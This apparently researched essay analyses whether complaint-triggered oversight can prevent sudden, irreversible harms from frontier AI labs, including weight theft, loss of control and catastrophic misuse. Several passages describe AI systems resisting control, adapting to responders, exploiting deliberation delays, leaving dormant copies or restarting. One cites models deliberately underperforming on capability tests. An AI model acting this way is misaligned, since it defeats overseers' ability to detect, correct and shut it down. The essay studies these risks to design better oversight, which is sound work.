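# Complaint-triggered oversight when AI harms may be sudden and irreversible

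## Alarm-based oversight and why irreversible harm is a hard case for it

In alarm-based oversight, the overseer acts only when someone reports a problem. A court works this way when it hears a case because an injured person has sued, and so does a tax office that opens an audit after a tip. The alternative is routine inspection, where the overseer looks for problems whether or not anyone has complained. Political scientists usually call the two approaches "fire-alarm" and "police-patrol" oversight, terms that McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) used in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, an article about the United States Congress.

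Governments now have to choose between inspections and alarms, or mix them, to oversee frontier AI labs, the organisations that develop the most capable AI models. Inspecting such a lab is expensive and requires people who understand the technology nearly as well as its own staff do. Waiting for someone to report a problem is cheaper. But the case for alarms was developed around harms that a legislature had time to correct, and some of the harms from frontier AI could be sudden and irreversible.

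### Why legislators prefer alarms

McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress did oversee executive agencies, but through alarms, a form of oversight that its critics were not counting. Those critics had long complained that Congress handed power to agencies and then failed to watch them. Magazinnik's *Introduction to the American Political Process*, a set of lecture slides from MIT, lists what patrols and alarms each involve. In a patrol system, legislators read documents, commission scientific studies, observe agencies in the field and hold hearings. In an alarm system, they pass laws that help citizens and interest groups do the watching, by giving them access to information, standing to challenge an agency in court, and help in acting together. Legislators have to do some work to build an alarm system, but it saves them from having to search for problems themselves.

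McCubbins later explained in *Abdication or Delegation?* that legislators have selfish reasons to like this arrangement. Other people do the work of finding problems. The problems that reach legislators are also ones that constituents care about, whereas a patrol may find violations that bother no voter. And legislators can claim credit for fixing a constituent's problem. McCubbins also thought alarms were likely to secure better compliance because they bring targeted rewards and sanctions, and he reported research showing that they were the most common kind of congressional oversight.

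An alarm can have an effect without ringing. Congress can overturn an agency's decision, refuse to fund it or, at the extreme, abolish the agency, a power that the political scientist Barry Weingast called "the big club behind the door". Officials who expect a complaint to trigger these sanctions will avoid the conduct that would provoke it. Cameron and Gordon (2021), in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, describe the same logic in the courts, where a panel of appeal judges may keep closer to Supreme Court doctrine if one of its members could signal a departure by dissenting. A silent alarm is therefore hard to interpret, because agencies may be behaving well or nobody may be able to see what they are doing.

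Much of the argument concerns the convenience of legislators, so it explains why Congress relies on alarms better than it shows whether alarms prevent harm. Elaine Kamarck is more critical of the same habits. In a study summarised in LegBranch's *Does Congress Need a Congressional Oversight Office?*, she argues that Congress reacts to surprise scandals, has grown less willing to monitor agencies in advance, and needs a new office to give it early warning.

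### What an alarm depends on

Alarm-based oversight works only if several conditions all hold. Someone must suffer from the violation, or at least care about it. That person must be able to see what caused the problem and have somewhere to complain. The overseer must believe the complaint and, by the time it acts, still be able to repair or contain the damage.

Ordinary government meets these conditions fairly often. A farmer who loses a subsidy knows which agency stopped it and can write to a representative the same day. Belief is more fragile. Cameron and Gordon modelled election challengers as sentinels, meaning people placed to notice a problem and report it. The challengers' alarms could be very informative, but only where voters could verify them at almost no cost. Otherwise the incumbent could dismiss the alarm as fake, and voters would often ignore it. (Sentinels may also have reasons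 of their own to exaggerate or keep quiet.)

In the congressional setting, a remedy nearly always exists, so the need for one is easy to overlook. If an agency issues a bad rule, Congress can repeal it the next year, and the delay means a year under that rule. American law even lets people raise the alarm before an agency decides. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency must first announce that it is considering an issue, take comments and deal with the evidence. McCubbins points out that an agency therefore cannot present elected officials with a fait accompli, and that interested groups can raise the alarm at any stage.

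Alarm-based oversight of AI does not have to wait for harm if a rule requires early disclosure. Labs can give notice of a training run or a release, but there is no such notice before a malicious user acts or a system malfunctions.

### Theft, loss of control and misuse

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Weight theft undermines alarm-based oversight at an early step, when someone has to notice the problem. Copying leaves the original in place, so the lab may not notice the theft, and the people the thief later harms have no way of knowing it occurred. If a security engineer does find traces, reporting within the lab works reasonably well because the engineer has a manager to tell and logs to show, though the lab may prefer not to tell a government. Remedying the theft is the larger problem, because the lab can fix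 the vulnerability the thief used but cannot take back the copy. The point of no return, after which no available action can undo or contain the harm, may come when the copying finishes.

Loss of control means an AI system acting outside its developer's control in ways the developer cannot promptly stop. Before it happens, the only people likely to see signs of it are those who build, test and run the system. They are not injured parties in the sense of the 1984 argument, since nothing has happened to them yet, and complaining may cost them their jobs. Their complaints may also not be believed, because odd behaviour in a test could be a software bug, a badly worded instruction or a real warning, and two competent colleagues can read the same log differently. If an overseer first hears of the problem once it is under way, the system is by definition already hard to stop. Some episodes would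 be small enough to contain anyway, but the worst might not be.

Catastrophic misuse is the use of an AI system by people who want to cause mass harm, for example with biological weapons or attacks on infrastructure. Of the three risks, it looks most like the classical case, because there would be many victims and they would certainly complain. However, they would complain too late, and they would see the effect without its cause. Hospital staff see patients but not the conversations in which somebody got help from a model, while the lab that can see those conversations can't see what the user does next. A partial remedy is still possible, because engineers can restore a power grid and health authorities can slow an outbreak, although neither can reverse the deaths.

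Deterrence also works differently for AI harms. In the congressional account, the agency that fears punishment is the one that would commit the violation. With AI, a thief, a malicious user or the AI system itself does the damage, and a government's power over the lab does not deter any of them. The government can only hope to deter carelessness at the lab, such as poor security, thin testing or lax control over who uses the model. Scholars of law and economics have long asked how much the threat of paying for an accident makes a firm more careful.

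### Penalties after the harm and rules before it

The economist Steven Shavell worked on that question while McCubbins and Schwartz were writing. His *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983), published in a law journal in 1984, compared making firms pay for the harm they cause with telling them beforehand how careful to be. Liability resembles an alarm system in which victims raise the alarm and a court is the overseer. It uses what victims know about how harm came about, and Shavell (2008) notes in *liability for accidents* that it costs nothing to administer until harm occurs.

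In Shavell's comparison, the choice between liability and regulation depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay in full, whether it might escape being sued, and what each system costs to run. A frontier lab understands its own systems better than any ministry does, which favours liability, as do the running costs. Ability to pay and the chance of escaping suit favour regulation, and they outweigh the other two factors when the harm is catastrophic.

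A companion paper, Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, shows why. Let x be what a firm spends on care, p(x) the probability of an accident, which falls as x rises, and h the size of the harm. Society does best when the firm chooses x to make x + p(x)h as small as possible. But a firm with assets y, which victims will sue with probability q, minimises a different sum:

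x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)

The firm therefore takes the care that would suit a harm of q · min(h, y). Once h is larger than y, the firm's care stops rising, however much worse the accident could be. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) notes that someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000. His larger example is an electric utility with assets of $100 million that builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses. If the loss would be $5 billion and a suit is certain, the utility will take the care appropriate to an accident one-fiftieth of the size. If victims would sue only half the time, the fraction is one-hundredth.

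Raising damages does not help when a firm cannot pay for the harm even once. The textbook correction for wrongdoers who sometimes escape liability is to multiply damages by 1/q, where q is the probability of being held liable, but such a firm cannot pay the multiple either. Insurance is only a limited remedy. If a person with $30,000 bought full cover for a $100,000 liability, seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise have fallen on the victim, so people with few assets may rationally decline to buy it. Cover can also make clients less careful when insurers cannot observe their behavior. Shavell gives the example of training a plant's operators, which an insurer may find hard to judge from outside. Much of what makes an AI lab safe or unsafe is probably also hard for an insurer to judge.

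Regulation is also imperfect in the model, because the regulator cannot observe how dangerous each firm is. It therefore sets one standard suited to the average firm, which is too strict for the safest firms and too lax for the most dangerous. Shavell concludes that combining liability and regulation is usually best, since firms with something to lose will exceed the required minimum, and the regulator can then set it lower. The exception, which bears directly on catastrophic AI risk, is that liability adds nothing when a firm's assets or its chance of being sued are low enough, so the regulator might as well rely on its standard alone.

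Penalties can still be useful against a frontier lab. A lab can afford to pay for many of the harms it might cause, such as a leak of customers' data, and liability can work normally for those. A government can also punish a lab for omitting a precaution instead of for causing a catastrophe. A fine for skipping a required test or failing to report a break-in can be set at a sum the lab is able to pay, and it is due whether or not harm follows. Shavell points out more generally that regulation and taxes based on expected harm do not require the firm to have large assets. They do require someone to discover that the precaution was missing, and no victim will come forward to report it.

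### Trial and error

Governments often improve their rules after something has gone wrong. The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener starts from the "tragedy of the commons", in which many users each have a reason to deplete a shared resource. According to CSER's *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, a summary of a lecture he gave, societies can overcome such tragedies if they learn through experience to act together. They cannot learn this way from rare catastrophes, which he calls "uncommons" risks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2002 that humanity cannot manage the risk of its own extinction by trial and error, because nobody would be left to learn from the error. Wiener (2016), in *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, argues that the best case for acting in advance rests on this inability to learn, not on uncertainty about the risk.

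Bostrom's version of the argument is strongest for extinction, since the survivors of an engineered epidemic would learn a great deal and would presumably write better rules. But an overseer who relied on alarms would still have failed to prevent the epidemic, and a thief who had copied a model would still have it. Wiener observes that the public tends to worry more than experts about familiar risks but less than experts about rare catastrophic ones. Legislators who rely on constituents' complaints will therefore hear little about a danger their constituents do not have in mind, and they will earn little credit for averting it. Wiener also warns that precaution can set the wrong priorities or trade one catastrophic risk for another, so the argument does not justify every precautionary restriction.

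Smaller failures and near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not, usually come before a catastrophe, and an overseer can learn from them. How much this helps depends heavily on reporting. Suppose that a given weakness produces nine lesser failures for every catastrophe, in random order. The chance that the catastrophe comes first is then one in ten. If people notice and report only a third of the lesser failures, the chance that the catastrophe comes before any reported warning is one in four. Reported failures also help only if the overseer acts on them.

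The reply also depends on the small failures having the same causes as the large one. That seems plausible for misuse, where clumsy attempts should outnumber competent ones. It is less clear for loss of control, since a more capable system may fail in ways its predecessors did not. The reply is weakest for theft, because a skilled thief may succeed undetected at the first attempt, and a lab that has seen no break-ins has learned very little about whether it could detect one.

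### The joint lab

A joint lab, meaning a frontier AI laboratory that several member governments own or govern together, makes most of these difficulties worse. The members know less about the systems than the technical staff who build them. Lupia and McCubbins (1994) observe in *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability* that an overseer in that position can watch the experts directly, ask them, or ask an informed outsider. But a joint lab would have strong security reasons to keep outsiders away, so the customers, journalists and competitors who might raise the alarm about an ordinary company would see little of its work. A joint lab would also be harder to punish. McCubbins notes that a US agency may escape sanction by pleasing a single party with the power to block legislation. Similarly, a lab whose members must all agree before they discipline it would need only one friendly government.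 Joint ownership eases Shavell's problem somewhat if the member states stand behind the lab's debts, because their treasuries are far larger than any company's assets, but the same governments would then be both paying the damages and deciding whether to press the claim.

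## Working out whether a warning would come in time

An alarm at any lab, including a joint one, can prevent harm only if warning time exceeds response time. Warning time runs from the first detectable sign of trouble to the point of no return. Response time is the time people need to notice the sign, check it, report it, decide what to do and do it. Congress seldom had to make this comparison, because it could still repeal a bad rule a year late.

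Both times start when a sign first becomes detectable, whether or not anyone detects it. If evidence of a break-in lies unread in a log for a week, that week counts towards response time. An organisation that measures its response time from when a report arrives will underestimate it.

### Where response time goes

Public health authorities keep unusually good records of what delays them. Many use the 7-1-7 target, which allows seven days from the first case to detect an outbreak, one more day to notify the public health authorities, and another seven days to complete the early response (Global Health NOW, 2026). Resolve to Save Lives' *The 7-1-7 target* presents it as a way for countries to find out what slows them down.

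Noticing a problem often depends on people outside the organisation that has to respond. *How 7-1-7 adoption is shaping outbreak performance in five countries* (7-1-7 Alliance, 2026), a summary of studies from Cambodia, Liberia, South Sudan, Thailand and Zambia, reports that the most widespread cause of delay was patients putting off seeking care. At an AI lab, a thief or an AI system may also be hiding the signs. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which models deliberately did badly on tests of their capabilities.

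Checking is slow when a confident answer needs specialist work. For polio, the 7-1-7 Alliance's *7-1-7 data insights* suggests allowing seven days for samples to reach a laboratory and another seven for the laboratory to confirm the result, so this step alone could take two weeks. Engineers at an AI lab may have to rerun a test many times to learn whether odd behaviour was a bug, and the behaviour may not recur.

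Reporting should be quick, but ordinary problems can delay it, as when poor network coverage held up notifications in Liberia. In a company, the delay is more likely to come from managers, lawyers and fear of the consequences. Public databases of AI incidents cannot make up for slow reporting, because they draw largely on news coverage. Gomez and colleagues note that the most automated of them, run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, processes events one to four days after they first register. Most entries in the AI Incident Database appear weeks or months after the event.

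Deciding can take longer than all the earlier steps combined if nobody knows who has the authority. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, an account of a closed meeting of 36 experts in December 2025, reports that regulators rarely have both the expertise to interpret what developers disclose and the legal power to act on it. In a joint lab, several governments may also have to agree. Chatham House, a foreign-policy institute in London, warns that improvising the whole response to an AI crisis would probably be too slow, and recommends preparing measures for particular situations in advance.

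Carrying out the decision takes equipment, money and access. Shortages of supplies, transport and funding slowed responses in Liberia, South Sudan and Zambia. A lab that has prepared can quickly stop a model on its own computers, but stopping copies running abroad requires help from other governments.

Automation can remove some of these steps, because an automatic cut-off does not wait for a report or a decision. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes automatic circuit-breakers, like the halts that suspend trading on a stock exchange, for accidental loss of control, for example when many AI systems interact faster than people can follow. For an AI system that actively resists, however, the paper recommends a planned series of escalating measures that people authorise as they go, because such a system would adapt to the response. The response would therefore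 still include time for human deliberation, and the system could exploit that delay.

### The chance of prevention

Nobody knows either time in advance, so an overseer has to work with probabilities. The chance that an alarm prevents the harm is the product of three chances:

chance of prevention = N × T × A

N is the chance that someone notices a sign. T is the chance that, if someone does, the warning time exceeds the response time. A is the chance that the action works if it comes in time.

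Suppose, for illustration, that N is 0.9, T is 0.5 and A is 0.8. The product is 0.36, so the alarm would fail to prevent nearly two harms in three, although none of the three numbers looks terrible by itself. Perfect noticing would raise the product only to 0.40 and a perfect remedy would raise it to 0.45, but a response that always came in time would raise it to 0.72. Adding ten percentage points to T would raise the chance of prevention by 7.2 points, compared with 4.5 for A and 4 for N. T is therefore the factor to work on, unless it is much more expensive to improve. If ten points of T cost twice as much as ten points of A, the same money would prevent more harm if spent on A.

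An overseer can raise T by responding faster or by finding an earlier warning sign. But raising N can lower T, because a more sensitive monitor detects more but also produces more false alarms for the same staff to check.

Gomez and colleagues compare two cyberattacks in which warning failed for different reasons. In the SolarWinds espionage campaign, intruders kept their access for about fourteen months before anyone discovered them, and compromised software updates reached roughly 18,000 organisations. Defenders had plenty of time to notice, so better monitoring could have helped. NotPetya, malware built to go off almost simultaneously across shared infrastructure, did more than $10 billion of damage. It left no time for detection, so only precautions already in place could have helped.

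A is easy to overestimate. Gruetzemacher distinguishes containment, which stops an incident from continuing, from neutralising the threat, which has to happen before anyone relaxes the containment. An AI system that resists control might leave dormant copies on scattered devices or restart itself when restrictions end, so a drill that ends when the systems are shut down tests only containment.

T and A are also conditional chances, so multiplying separately measured success rates can be misleading. *Implementing the 7-1-7 target to improve epidemic preparedness and response in Uganda* covers 42 health events from October 2021 to December 2022. Detection met its target in 52% of them, notification in 74% and early response in 45%. If success at each step were independent of the others, about 17% of events would have met all three targets, but 24% did. The sample is small, but we would expect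 such a gap if some events are easier to handle at every step. Similarly, a danger that is hard to notice may also be hard to confirm and stop.

### How much of the harm is reversible

Some of the damage usually becomes permanent before the rest, so there is usually no single point of no return. Gomez and colleagues divide recovery into four layers and assess them in order: containment, control, the technical state and the social state. For each layer they define a number D, the share of the change that nobody can reverse, which runs from 0 (full recovery) to 1 (no recovery). Responders can judge containment within hours and control within days or weeks. The technical state takes weeks or months to assess, and the social state may take years.

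Because the later answers come so late, the framework starts from the worst case consistent with the first reports and revises it as evidence arrives. The reasoning comes from the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, who showed in 1974 that keeping options open until more is known has value when damage may be irreversible and its consequences are uncertain. An overseer who wrongly treats an incident as minor may lose options that a later correction cannot restore.

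The three AI risks become irreversible at different layers.

| Layer | Weight theft | Loss of control | Catastrophic misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment: can anyone halt the harmful process? | Yes, until the copying finishes | Usually, while the system runs only on known computers | The lab can cut off the user but cannot take back what the user learned |
| Control: can the responsible party direct or shut down the system again? | Yes for the original, no for the copy | At great cost, or not at all | The lab normally keeps control throughout |
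| Technical state: can engineers restore models, data and networks? | The original is intact, but its secrecy is gone | Yes, if clean backups exist and no hidden copies survive | Often, after an attack on infrastructure |
| Social state: can society return to how it was? | Depends on what the thief does | Uncertain, perhaps for years | Never for the deaths, slowly for trust and institutions |

The theft of a model can become irreversible at the first two layers of Gomez and colleagues' framework at the same time, before it has hurt anyone. If the responsible party cannot regain control, they score every later layer as fully irreversible. That is a sensible starting assumption for a stolen model, but it may be too pessimistic, since the thief may lack the computers to run the model or the police may seize the copy.

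Loss of control fits the order best. Gruetzemacher distinguishes cases where regaining control would be "extremely costly" from those where it would be "impossible". A response plan is useful only in the first kind of case. Preparation can make it possible to regain control in some incidents where it otherwise would not be, for example by fitting power plants with physical shutdown controls that people can operate and no software can override. Such measures lengthen warning time because they postpone the point after which nothing more can be done.

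Misuse does not follow the framework's sequence, in which society recovers only after the technical system works properly again. If a lab's model helped someone make a pathogen, the model may work normally and remain fully under the lab's control while the epidemic spreads. Checking the AI system first would falsely reassure the overseer.

Overseers have to judge warning time separately for each layer of defence. An alarm may come too late to stop a thief from copying a model but in time to stop the thief from using it. An overseer who drops the case once the copy exists gives up the chance to prevent its use.

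### Response times in other fields

The three parts of 7-1-7 add up to at most fifteen days. Whether that is fast enough depends on the disease. In fifteen days, an outbreak grows eightfold if cases double every five days and about 180-fold if they double every two. Global Health NOW describes eleven countries that used the target to find and stop outbreaks quickly, but a list of successes cannot show how often countries missed the target or met it but were still too slow.

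Countries often miss this target. AFENET, an African network for training field epidemiologists, describes a review of 14 events in Tanzania in which 86% met the notification target and 79% met the response target, but only 43% met all three targets. Early detection remained the main gap. Familiarity with a hazard seems to help. In Zambia, according to the 7-1-7 Alliance, 60% of cholera events met the full target, compared with 33% for mpox and unfamiliar hazards. In Thailand, 95% of outbreaks of dangerous communicable diseases met the notification target and 99% met the response target. Countries can evidently become very quick at handling familiar dangers, but a catastrophe caused by AI would presumably be unfamiliar.

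In computer networks, harm can spread within minutes. Breakout time is the time between an intruder's first access and their first move to another system. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) reports that it averaged 29 minutes for criminal intrusions in 2025. The change in speed it reports implies an average of about 48 minutes in 2024. The fastest breakout took 27 seconds. In one intrusion, data began to leave the network within four minutes.

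Discovery takes far longer. Dwell time is how long an intruder remains in a network before anyone finds out. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a summary of investigations by the security firm Mandiant, gives a median dwell time of 14 days for 2025, up from 11. The median for espionage was 122 days, and intruders using one type of malware stayed for nearly 400 days. Many organisations delete their logs after 90 days, so they could no longer see how an intruder who had stayed that long got in. Organisations found the first evidence themselves in 52% of cases and learned of the intrusion from outside in the rest.

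Fourteen days is about 700 times as long as 29 minutes, but that ratio exaggerates the usual gap. The dwell times come from breaches serious enough for a client to call in investigators, and a company that ejects an intruder in ten minutes has less reason to do so. The harm is also not yet irreversible when an intruder reaches a second machine. Even so, a well-run response may be too slow. *The 29-Minute Breakout* (2026), an article on the community site Hacklido, cites an older industry benchmark that allowed one minute to detect an intrusion, ten to investigate it and sixty to remedy it. The last step alone is allowed about twice the average breakout time.

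Someone stealing model weights might hide for months, like a spy, and then copy the weights in much less time. Those months would give the lab a long warning time, but only if it noticed the intruder before the copying began.

Missile warning leaves the least time to respond. A land-based intercontinental missile takes roughly half an hour to reach its target, and one from a submarine close to the coast may take ten or fifteen minutes. Detection and confirmation take up part of that time, so a leader may have only a few minutes to decide. Nuclear-armed states manage this by running their sensors continuously, settling beforehand who decides, and rehearsing a short list of options. They also accept a risk of acting on a false warning. Governments can therefore respond within minutes, but only to a threat they have defined in advance, and only by bearing the expense and risk of constant readiness.

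### Common errors

A common error is to measure warning time from the harm instead of from the first sign. The 7-1-7 clock starts with the first case, which makes sense when the aim is to prevent an epidemic. For an engineered pathogen, the first case would come after the release, but there might have been signs for months in the user's conversations with a model or purchases of equipment. An overseer who counts from the first patient will conclude that there was hardly any warning and may never look for the earlier signs. Rules can contain the same mistake. Gomez and Machado warn in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* that if escalation requires confirmed harm, the time to intervene may already have passed.

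Plans also tend to leave out the time needed to decide. Neither 7-1-7 nor the older network benchmark has a separate allowance for it. That may be tolerable where a health officer or security team already has the authority to act, but a joint lab may need its member governments to agree first. Suppose its engineers need six hours to notice, check and report a problem, and one hour to shut the model down. If the governments need two days to agree, the response takes 55 hours instead of seven, and halving all the technical work would save only three and a half. A duty to report does not remove this delay. The Future Society points out that California, New York and the European Union now require reports of AI incidents, while the United States has no federal plan for what to do when a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold.

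An average can mislead even when it measures the right interval. Suppose a danger gives one hour of warning in half of all cases and ten days in the other half. The average warning is about five days, but a one-day response would come too late half the time. That would be enough to produce the T of 0.5 in the earlier example. Medians can also mislead. AFENET reports a median detection time of 4.5 days for the Tanzanian events, well within the seven-day target, but about a quarter of them took nine days or more. Mandiant (2026) attributes the rise in its median dwell time largely to a subset of intruders who stay hidden much longer, so the 14-day median describes neither them nor the criminals who attack immediately.

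An overseer can accept failing in the fastest cases if the harm is repairable and it does well in the rest, but a single failure may be too many when the harm is irreversible. For irreversible harm, it should therefore compare a slow but realistic response time with the shortest plausible warning, and repeat the comparison because warning times change. Some criminals, for example, break into networks and then pass the access to another group, which does the serious damage. According to Kutscher, the median time before that hand-off was more than eight hours in 2022 and 22 seconds in 2025. A security team that needed four hours to respond would have beaten the typical hand-off in 2022 but, with the same staff and procedures, would have been almost four hours late in 2025.

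## Choosing who can raise the alarm

One way to shorten response time is to have someone who will notice the first sign of trouble and report it the same day. At a frontier AI lab, staff are usually best able to notice trouble, but they also have the most to lose by reporting it. Outsiders can speak more freely, but they tend to see less and find out later.

### What each sentinel can see

| Sentinel | What it can observe | How early | Reasons to speak | Reasons to keep quiet |
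|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab staff | Training, internal tests, security logs | Often before release | Conscience, professional pride | Job, shares, visa, friendships |
| Automated monitors | Network traffic, users' requests, the actions of AI systems | Seconds to minutes | None of their own | None, but people can switch them off |
| Outside evaluators | The model the lab gives them | Before release, if the lab allows it | A reputation for finding problems | Future contracts and access |
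| Users and victims | Released products and the damage they do | Usually once harm has begun | Compensation, protection | Little, unless the user is the culprit |
| Member governments' seconded staff | Whatever their clearance allows | Nearly as early as lab staff | Their government wants to know | Colleagues' trust, their government's own interests |

Only automated monitors are quick enough for the fastest network intrusions. But a manager who is tired of false alarms can turn a monitor off or raise its threshold. An overseer who relies on a lab's monitors should therefore receive the alerts directly, or at least be told whenever someone changes the monitors' settings.

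Outside evaluators test models for dangerous abilities and can compare one lab's system with another's. But they learn little from these tests about the security of the network where a model's weights are stored, and an evaluator that depends on a lab's goodwill may soften its findings. Victims can speak without anyone's permission and are sometimes the first to do so, as the AI-hosting company Hugging Face was after a breach in July 2026. However, they can only report harm that has already reached them.

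Staff whom member governments send to a joint lab could see nearly as much as its own employees. Their governments would want to hear from them, but those governments have their own interests. One that expects to gain from a new model may withhold bad news, and one that has fallen behind the other members may exaggerate it. Colleagues who suspect a seconded engineer of collecting secrets for their government will tell that engineer less.

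Adding a second group that can raise the alarm helps most when it notices problems the first group misses. If lab staff would notice 60% of problems and evaluators 50%, and their failures are independent, together they would notice 80%. If the evaluators notice only problems that the staff also notice, the total stays at 60%. The evaluators may still be useful, because staff who notice a problem do not always report it.

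### Sentinels with interests of their own

Complaints mislead an overseer when only one kind of mistake produces them. *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency* (Prendergast, 2003) models an official who must grant or refuse something, such as a medical procedure or an immigration permit. The client wants it whether or not granting it would be right, and knows which is the case, while the official has only an informed guess. A client who is wrongly refused complains, and the overseer may investigate and punish the error, but a client whose request is wrongly granted says nothing.

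Let q be the official's confidence that refusal is right, c the chance of an investigation after a complaint, and s the chance of an investigation when nobody complains. Refusing leads to punishment with probability (1 − q)c, and agreeing leads to it with probability qs. An official who wants to avoid punishment will therefore refuse only if

(1 − q) · c ≤ q · s

Suppose the official is 80% sure that a request should be refused, and the overseer investigates 90% of cases with a complaint but only 10% of those without one. Refusing then carries an 18% risk of punishment (20% × 90%) and granting the request an 8% risk (80% × 10%), so the official grants a request that is probably unjustified.

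Prendergast's overseer can correct this by ignoring some justified complaints, which lowers c, or by checking more of the cases nobody has complained about, which raises s. In the example, raising s from 10% to 22.5% would be enough. The overseer can also let officials take longer to decide, so that they are surer when they refuse. Prendergast (2016), in *Bureaucratic Responses*, makes the stronger claim that bureaucracies ignore their clients' most credible complaints.

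An AI lab's users complain when a model refuses a legitimate request, but someone who gets dangerous help will not complain about receiving it. Inside the lab, a product team will object if a safety reviewer blocks a release, but not if the reviewer approves it too easily. An overseer who judges reviewers by complaints will therefore push them towards approval. To counter this, the overseer should check a sample of uncontested approvals rather than ignore complaints, since one of them might concern a catastrophe.

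Too many alarms can also do damage, even if they are all true. In *Whistleblowing and Compliance in the Judicial Hierarchy*, Beim, Hirsch and Kastellec model a lower court that may depart from a higher court's wishes and a whistleblower who knows the facts of the case. The higher court learns those facts only if it takes the time to review the case. The whistleblower loses something by speaking and never raises a false alarm, because a review would reveal the truth.

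The higher court has to guess from the alarm how serious the departure is. Suppose that a review costs 30 units and that ten serious violations a year each do 100 units of harm. If the whistleblower reports only those, every alarm is worth a review. If the whistleblower also reports forty minor violations that do 5 units of harm each, the average alarm is worth only 24. A court that cannot tell the cases apart would then do better to ignore them all. (In the actual model the cost of a review varies, so the court's response weakens gradually.)

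When a whistleblower raises the alarm often, the higher court finds each alarm less credible. The lower court anticipates this and departs from the higher court's wishes more often than it would if alarms were rarer. Beim and colleagues find that compliance is highest when the whistleblower raises the alarm fairly often but not too often. Even a whistleblower who wants exactly what the higher court wants raises the alarm too often, because she considers how it affects the case in front of her, not how it makes other alarms less credible.

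Automated monitors are especially prone to this problem because each alarm takes almost no effort to send. But the argument is weaker when the worst harm is very large. If the ten serious violations each did 10,000 units of harm, the average alarm would represent about 2,000 units, and the overseer should investigate all fifty, though it might run out of staff. A monitor can help by reporting how serious an event looks, which the model's on-or-off alarm cannot convey.

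To reach their conclusion that alarms must be easy to verify, Cameron and Gordon compared a neutral observer, a rival who gains when the incumbent looks bad, and an interested party who always wants the same policy. Their example of an interested party is an engineers' association that favours infrastructure spending whatever the state of the bridges. If voters cannot check what they hear, the rival will allege failure and the association will call for spending regardless of the truth, so voters learn nothing from either. They can then trust only an observer they know to be neutral.

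When voters can check the evidence, the rival becomes useful because he publishes all the bad news he has. He hides the good news, but the incumbent publishes it, so together they disclose everything. The interested party remains a problem because an incumbent can avoid its criticism by adopting the policy it wants.

Checkable alarms can also distort decisions. In the model, a less able incumbent may choose inaction, even when she thinks action is right, if mistaken action is more likely to be exposed than mistaken inaction. If her information is right 60% of the time, she will do this once a rival is more than one and a half times as likely to obtain evidence about action as about inaction. A lab deciding whether to test for dangerous abilities faces a similar temptation, because if it never runs the test, there is no bad result that could leak.

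A joint lab could make use of the rivalry between its members. Staff seconded from governments with opposing interests would have reasons to report different things, and the overseer could hear both sides. This works only if the lab keeps records that the overseer can consult quickly and that nobody in the lab can alter. Without such records, each government will dismiss the other's warnings as politically motivated.

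### What secrecy does to alarms

Few outsiders can see enough of an intelligence agency's work to complain about it. In *The Roots of Weak Congressional Intelligence Oversight*, Zegart found that only 1,101 of the 25,189 interest groups in a 2008 directory, about 4%, dealt with foreign policy. Intelligence attracts even less interest-group support, partly because so much of it is secret. Makers of spy satellites have to lobby in private, unlike makers of fighter planes, who can lobby publicly for a $28 billion programme.

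The overseers are also badly placed to notice problems. Only two of the 535 members of the Congress that Zegart examined had worked in an intelligence agency. Bob Graham, a former chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told her that learning the basics took half of a member's eight-year term. In 2005, the House Intelligence Committee held 23 hearings, while the committee responsible for foreign affairs held 104. Zegart acknowledges that such counts don't measure the deterrent effect of a possible hearing.

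*"Eyes on Spies," by Amy B. Zegart* (Anderson, 2011) reviews Zegart's book on congressional oversight of intelligence and connects her findings to the theory of patrols and alarms. Much of the literature on that theory concludes that Congress gets roughly the right amount of oversight from the two together, but Zegart denies that this is true of intelligence. Anderson adds that members earn little credit for good questions asked in secret but share the blame if they knew about something that later becomes a scandal, so they may prefer not to know.

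Secrecy limits even overseers. War on the Rocks, a national security site, describes committees that give some of their few staff access to one agency's sensitive work and others access to another's, so very few people can examine any one issue. *A Candid Look at the Senate Intelligence Committee* (Federation of American Scientists, 2013) reports that the committee stopped its former general counsel from speaking on the record about how it functions.

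A commercial AI lab is less closed than an intelligence agency. Many people use its products, academics and rivals probe its released models, and its staff move between companies. These outsiders can raise an alarm about a model already on sale, but they can't see an unreleased model, an internal test that went wrong or a theft from the lab's network. For those dangers, a lab is nearly as closed as an intelligence agency. Voters probably care more about AI than about satellites, so legislators may earn more credit for overseeing it, though mostly for dealing with harms voters can see.

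The likeness would be much closer for a joint lab that classified its work, where an employee who spoke to a journalist might be prosecuted as well as fired. Zegart's evidence suggests such a lab should not count on its members' legislatures to make up for the lack of outside scrutiny.

### How well tips work

There are good figures on who reports workplace fraud. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' study *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. Tips uncovered 43% of them, nearly three times as many as internal audit, the next most common method. Employees supplied 55% of the tips and customers 21%.

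Tips did less well on speed. Frauds detected through a tip had lasted a median of 12 months, the same as for all cases. Surveillance found fewer frauds but took a median of six months, and automated monitoring took seven. Formal reporting channels seem to help, since frauds lasted 11 months in organisations that had them and 17 months in those without. Some of that difference may come from other precautions, because an organisation that sets up a hotline is probably more careful in general.

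These durations run from the start of the fraud, so they don't show how long witnesses hesitated before speaking. They also leave out frauds that nobody has discovered. Tips uncovered 43% of the frauds that examiners know about, but they may uncover a much smaller share of all fraud.

A year's delay is expensive in a fraud case, though a late tip still saves money, since ACFE puts the typical loss at $9,400 for each month a scheme continues. But if someone steals a model's weights, a tip eleven months later would probably come too late to stop the thief from running the model or passing it on.

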